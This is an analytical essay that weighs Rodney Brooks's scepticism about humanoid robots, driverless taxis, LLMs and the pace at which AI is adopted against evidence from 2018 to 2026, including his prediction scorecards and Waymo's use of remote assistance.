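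The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that a person who learned a skill with touch will struggle if she suddenly loses that sense, but a machine might learn the same skill from other signals. Another reader noted that sceptics once said a computer could never master language without experience of the things words refer to, and large language models proved them wrong. Brooks admits in the essay that their success surprised him too. His argument about touch could fail in the same way, though companies have no data for training robot hands that compares with the internet's store of text. Some makers are also adding touch. The futurist Richard van Hooijdonk reports that Figure's newer robot can detect a pressure of three grams.

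Brooks's safety argument rests on simpler physics. Today's walking robots stay upright by driving their motors hard whenever they begin to tip, and if they fall anyway, their legs may swing with great force. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so Brooks reckons that it takes 8 times the energy to move. If it falls, its weight also drops from twice the height, which gives 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Makers can build lighter robots, but those can't support an elderly person who needs help getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want them for.

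In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks adds that the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all involve a person operating the machine remotely, as do their live demonstrations of handling objects. Remote operation can make a robot useful sooner, but somebody has to pay the operator, so the maker loses much of the saving on labour.

He also mentions a company head who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030. The United States has roughly 133 million households, so this would take about 13 million robots. Judging by its sales totals, iRobot took about 12 years to sell that many home robots worldwide, most of them for a few hundred dollars.

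EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) puts worldwide humanoid sales in the first half of 2026 at 36,000, including 6,000 full-sized models that could do more than run through programmed movements. If the second half matches the first, annual sales would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year to put 13 million humanoids in American homes by the end of 2030, even if every robot sold went to one. Even optimistic bank forecasts are far lower. Bank of America expects worldwide shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026), which would total about 2.4 million robots over the five years if growth is steady. JPMorgan expects American production to reach only 300,000 to 400,000 units by 2030, according to Gunn's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026).

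Brooks goes too far when he says no technology has ever come close to spreading this fast. The share of American homes with a television went from almost nothing in 1946 to about 9% in 1950. But those televisions worked and radio factories could make them, advantages that humanoids don't yet have.

### What the makers say, and what Brooks sells

The humanoid makers' best reply starts from Brooks's own point that the Roomba was easy to sell because it fitted into homes as they were. A capable humanoid would fit into any place built for people. Figure's chief executive argues that the alternative is millions of different robots, each for its own task. Makers could produce a single design in much larger numbers, which would lower its price. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 by 2030. That is well within the fourfold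 reduction Brooks allows, so the two sides may not be far apart on cost.

1X says the mechanisms in its household robot, NEO, make it safe around people, according to The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025). A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, wrote that the company's humanoids work in areas separated from people, as many industrial robots do. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave those areas. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not.

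It is harder to settle how reliable a household robot has to be. Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in an August 2026 speech that humanoids were nearing their "ChatGPT moment", which he defined as succeeding at about 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places (Jungco, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'*, 2026). Such a robot would fail 200 times as often as Brooks's 99.9% standard permits. It might still sell if its failures, such as folding a towel badly, were as harmless as a Roomba's, but it wouldn't if it dropped pans or fell near children. Wang also says that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development is slow (International Business Times, *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade*, 2026).

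Brooks has a commercial interest in this dispute as chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes Carter, a wheeled robot for warehouses and factories. He writes that investors have asked him why the company bothers with wheels when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years, so enthusiasm for humanoids may be costing it money. The company is still small and had recently deployed its hundredth Carter when Heater interviewed him for *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*. Brooks also expects the successful "humanoids" of the next fifteen years to have wheels for feet and, in many cases, simple grippers for hands, which would make them more like the robots he sells.

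His interest is a reason to check his claims, but the physics of a falling robot and the household arithmetic don't depend on his word. He also has experience with humanoids. He began building them at MIT in 1992, and Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them, though without legs. In a 1998 slide, he made much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies make today.

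## How his forecasts and his argument have held up, 2018 to 2026

On 1 January each year, Brooks publishes a scorecard of the forecasts he made in 2018 about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight. He has promised to continue until 2050, when he will be 95. When he settles a forecast, he colours its date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and the event happened sooner than he allowed, and blue if he was too optimistic (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*).

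In July 2026 Brooks settled seven more forecasts. Some weren't due for another 18 months, but he thought the outcome was no longer in doubt. That left 19 open forecasts, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). None of the 19 has a date before 2030.

### The trouble with "no earlier than"

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast is correct as long as the event doesn't happen before the stated date. Someone who had written "NET 2040" beside every item in 2018 would have made very few mistakes so far. Such forecasts can show that Brooks was too pessimistic, but hardly ever that he was too optimistic.

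Of the 19 open forecasts, 17 would come out right if technology stood still until 2050. Twelve of these are NETs ("no earlier than" a given date) and five are NIMLs ("not in my lifetime"). In the other two, Brooks predicts that a major city will close a sizeable area to human drivers by 2031 and that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040.

This affected his score on the seven dates he settled in July. Six were NETs, and he marked all six as right. For the seventh, a BY, he had predicted that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and he marked himself too optimistic.

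In 2018 Brooks forecast that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) reclassified the forecast as too optimistic and asked whether he deserved credit for it when nobody was working on such lanes. A year later, in *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 forecasts as accurate and one as too pessimistic. The freeway lane was still the only car forecast he had reclassified as too optimistic in this way.

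A NET such as "not before 2021" was informative because powerful people were promising earlier dates. Brooks keeps a slide of predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of the 20 had passed, and Brooks says that none of those 18 had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all the ones on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

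His few BY forecasts are a harder test, and for hardware the results are mixed. Of the four that have fallen due, two came true. Virgin Galactic flew people to the edge of space in December 2018, just before his deadline, and SpaceX launched people into orbit in 2020, a year before his deadline. His forecast for tourist flights failed, as did his forecast that a second American company would put people into orbit by 2022. He now thinks the 2031 date for closing part of a city to human drivers is in "grave danger". The misses are better evidence for his general view than most of the green entries, because he tried to allow for delay and still didn't allow enough.

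### Robots in the home

| What the robot must do | Lab demonstration | Product | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | NET 2026 | NET 2030 (expensive), NET 2035 (affordable) | No demonstration yet, and the product dates now look too early |
| Give an old person physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing | None given | NET 2028 | Right, and the true date is much later |
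| Carry a parcel from a van and put it inside the front door | NET 2025 | NET 2028 | Right, with nothing likely this decade |

Brooks takes no pleasure in the result for elder care. He had expected governments and research funders to see that a shortage of care workers was coming soon and to pay for the basic research, but they didn't. In January 2026 he acknowledged that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single care tasks. By July he said that nobody had a solid demonstration of a robot for even one task, meaning one that works repeatedly.

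On delivery robots, he points to a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and leaves a package at the door. The pavement is wide, there are three steps, and the only obstacle is an electric scooter. He thinks companies have since made slicker films but are not much closer to making such deliveries. Food-delivery robots run on real streets, but he counts at least three people in every delivery: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over.

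Whether the home-navigation forecast has held up depends more on how one judges it. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigate a house very well, but neither can climb a step. Four-legged robots can climb stairs, but Brooks refuses to count them because they move their legs too violently to be safe around children and can't do anything useful when they get to the top. That is a fair objection to a product but a less convincing one to a lab demonstration, because in 2018 he asked only for a robot that could get around. A more lenient judge might say that the demonstration came earlier than he predicted and that he was therefore too pessimistic.

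### Waymo and the people behind it

The clearest problem in his record is his forecasts about driverless taxis. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he was asked when San Francisco would have a driverless service between any two points. "Certainly not 10 years from now," he said. "It's going to be longer." He thought a simpler service, with more or less fixed stops on the wide streets north of Market Street, was only a few years off.

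Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave 4 million rides in 2024. Brooks (2025) conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, though it arrived eight years before the date he had given. An estimate from August 2025 put 800 Waymos in San Francisco and about 1,840 in five cities. A year later Brooks wrote that the company was licensed to run up to about 4,000 in San Francisco, though far fewer may be on the road. Waymo planned to double its American cities to ten during 2026. In May, however, it withdrew from freeways after safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars helped to jam the north side of San Francisco for hours.

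In January 2025 Brooks created a new category for the 2032 forecast, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category is for technology that looks like what he said would take longer but depends on people the companies seldom mention. He also seems to consider the forecast closed. In July 2026 he counted six dated car forecasts still open between 2031 and 2045, but his table lists seven dates in that range, so he evidently left this one out.

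His argument relies on remote intervention, in which a distant person helps a machine that otherwise runs by itself. He counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Other staff can send the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, paid around $20 a time through an app called Honk, go out to the car for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

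Waymo described the second crew's work after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its cars blocked intersections. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for "a confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks interprets these checks as a person looking at the camera images and telling the car what to do. His account is broadly consistent with Waymo's, and he accepts that the staff don't steer or brake the cars.

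Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need this help, so its cost can only be roughly estimated. Brooks has given figures of every one to two miles and, later, every few miles, without saying where they come from. If he is right about two miles, and if a taxi averages 12 miles an hour in a city and each request takes 30 seconds (both guesses), a car needs help six times an hour, for three minutes in all. One person working without a break could then look after 20 cars. Even with plenty of time between requests, the help would cost a small fraction of what drivers would. The power cut showed that the arrangement is weak when all the cars may need help at once.

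### Did the definition move?

In a comment dated January 2019, well before Waymo opened in San Francisco, Brooks wrote that a driverless taxi must have no human "in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". Critics who accuse him of changing the rules after Waymo had met them are therefore not quite right, but he did apply the rule inconsistently. After riding in San Francisco in 2022 with Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, he called the service "truly driverless". Cruise later admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time, and in January 2024 Brooks announced in capital letters that this was not driverless. He had learned something new about the cars, so it was reasonable to change his mind.

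His treatment of another forecast is harder to defend. In 2018 he said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he decided that services with remote staff could count toward the 50, since the world had changed. That change doesn't put his forecast at risk, because Waymo would still have to go from ten cities to 50 in a single year. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, he would have to colour it red.

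Brooks had a better defence in his original post, where he wrote that his car milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Waymo's annual revenue was running at about $350 million in late 2025, and Brooks thinks the company had spent well over $10 billion by the end of 2024. The forecast could still prove right if the test is whether the service makes money. He can also point to the words "arbitrary pick and drop off locations", since Waymo chooses where to stop. In the summer of 2026, one of its cars left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

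Still, most people reading the forecast in 2018 would have pictured a passenger getting into an empty car and riding across a city. Waymo sold millions of such rides eight years before the date he gave. He was too pessimistic about that, even if he turns out to be right about the money.

The date of one forecast has changed, although Brooks says he has never altered the originals. The first robotaxi forecast, for a service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, was NET 2022 in a stored copy of the 2018 post and in the January 2020 scorecard. By January 2022 it was NET 2021, and it was still NET 2021 in July 2026. A copying error seems likely, because the row for freeway lanes, two lines above, also has NET 2021. The change doesn't affect the result, because by his reckoning no such service existed before 2022.

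### The "next big thing"

In 2018 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, dominated AI. Brooks forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond it would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He also predicted that it would be something researchers had already published papers on. He counts large language models (LLMs) as fulfilling this forecast in 2023, as did the Los Angeles Times in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). The key paper behind them, on a network design called the transformer, came out in June 2017.

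But LLMs are a form of deep learning. In January 2022 Brooks wrote that the candidates for the next big thing, including transformers, all seemed to derive from deep learning in some way. He said he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else came along. He also thought that large language models were "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". A year later he guessed that the next big thing would be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

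An exchange from 2018 gives his generous score some support. A commenter called Yann told Brooks that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, and Brooks replied that he hadn't meant it would. He expected the excitement to move to a new "poster child" for AI, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. LLMs easily meet that standard. Brooks correctly predicted a new craze, and it arrived within his range of dates, which he admits was lucky. But he wrongly expected a break with deep learning, and he missed the importance of the technology at the time.

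He judged his forecast about conversation more harshly. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 companies would have deployed an agent that could keep track of long-term context and didn't easily fall into repetitive patterns. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, because an LLM has access only to the text in its current input and would need some additional form of memory. But since 2024 ChatGPT had been able to save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones. This memory is crude and far from the understanding of a person's life that Brooks wants, but his 2018 forecast didn't require that, so he could have claimed a success on memory. It is more doubtful that chatbots avoid recognizable patterns, because people who read a lot of their prose come to notice them.

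### Does software still take 20 years?

Brooks's individual forecasts rest on his claim that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. If mass adoption means very large numbers of users, it took a fifth of the time he allows. The users already had phones and internet connections, and they could try a chatbot without anyone's permission.

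Brooks is mainly thinking of organisations, which have to change how they work before new software does them much good. His closest precedents are in medicine. In 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the company said it might have an assistant for doctors ready in as little as 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better within five years. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever, and that they used deep learning to spot things they might otherwise miss.

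Programming should be the easiest test for AI at work, since programmers like new tools and their product is software. In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged that coding assistants had made "real progress". MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

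A rough calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that coding takes a share *p* of the work of producing a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/2.8} = 1.3, \qquad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.36$$

On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The exact share is unreliable, because the calculation treats activity as speed and uses the top of the study's range. But the calculation shows how a very large gain in one task can become a modest gain in finished products. The modest gain in downloads suggests a further delay in getting people to use those products.

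Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects appear. Brooks agrees about organisations but also tends to doubt AI's abilities. In January 2025 he wrote that AI was not on the verge of replacing scientists or eliminating coding as a job. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the safer position, because another leap in AI's abilities would not refute it.

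### If AI can do the deploying

When a reader suggested in August 2026 that adoption was speeding up, Brooks answered with his "this time is different" objection. He had made it at greater length in January 2025, listing waves of excitement about AI that he had lived through and noting that each time people thought the end was in sight. Those past cases are a good guide only if the new one shares whatever made them slow.

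In one respect it may not. Brooks says software spreads slowly because businesses don't want to re-engineer themselves around it, and many wait to see how others get on. Unix couldn't install itself, move a company's old records across or teach the staff. An AI agent can already write software, and a good enough one could do much of this work. It could also use a company's existing programs through the same screens as an employee, so the company would have less to re-engineer. AI would then speed up the other 64% in the calculation above as well. New firms could build themselves around such agents from the start and take customers from older firms that were still deciding whether to use them.

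AI that does research would shorten an earlier stage, the 10 to 20 years Brooks allows for research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this prospect seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap matters here because nobody can quickly test whether a hospital has reorganised itself well, as they can test a program.

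Another of Brooks's readers attributed the delay in deployment to "integration, liability and habit". AI agents could do much of the integration. They can do less about liability, because a company that lets an agent approve loans or change a patient's treatment is still responsible for the mistakes. Habit could either speed up deployment or slow it down. In four years, a billion people have got into the habit of asking a chatbot, but the 2026 programming study suggests that even software companies, which already have the tools, have not yet turned most of the extra code into products that people use.
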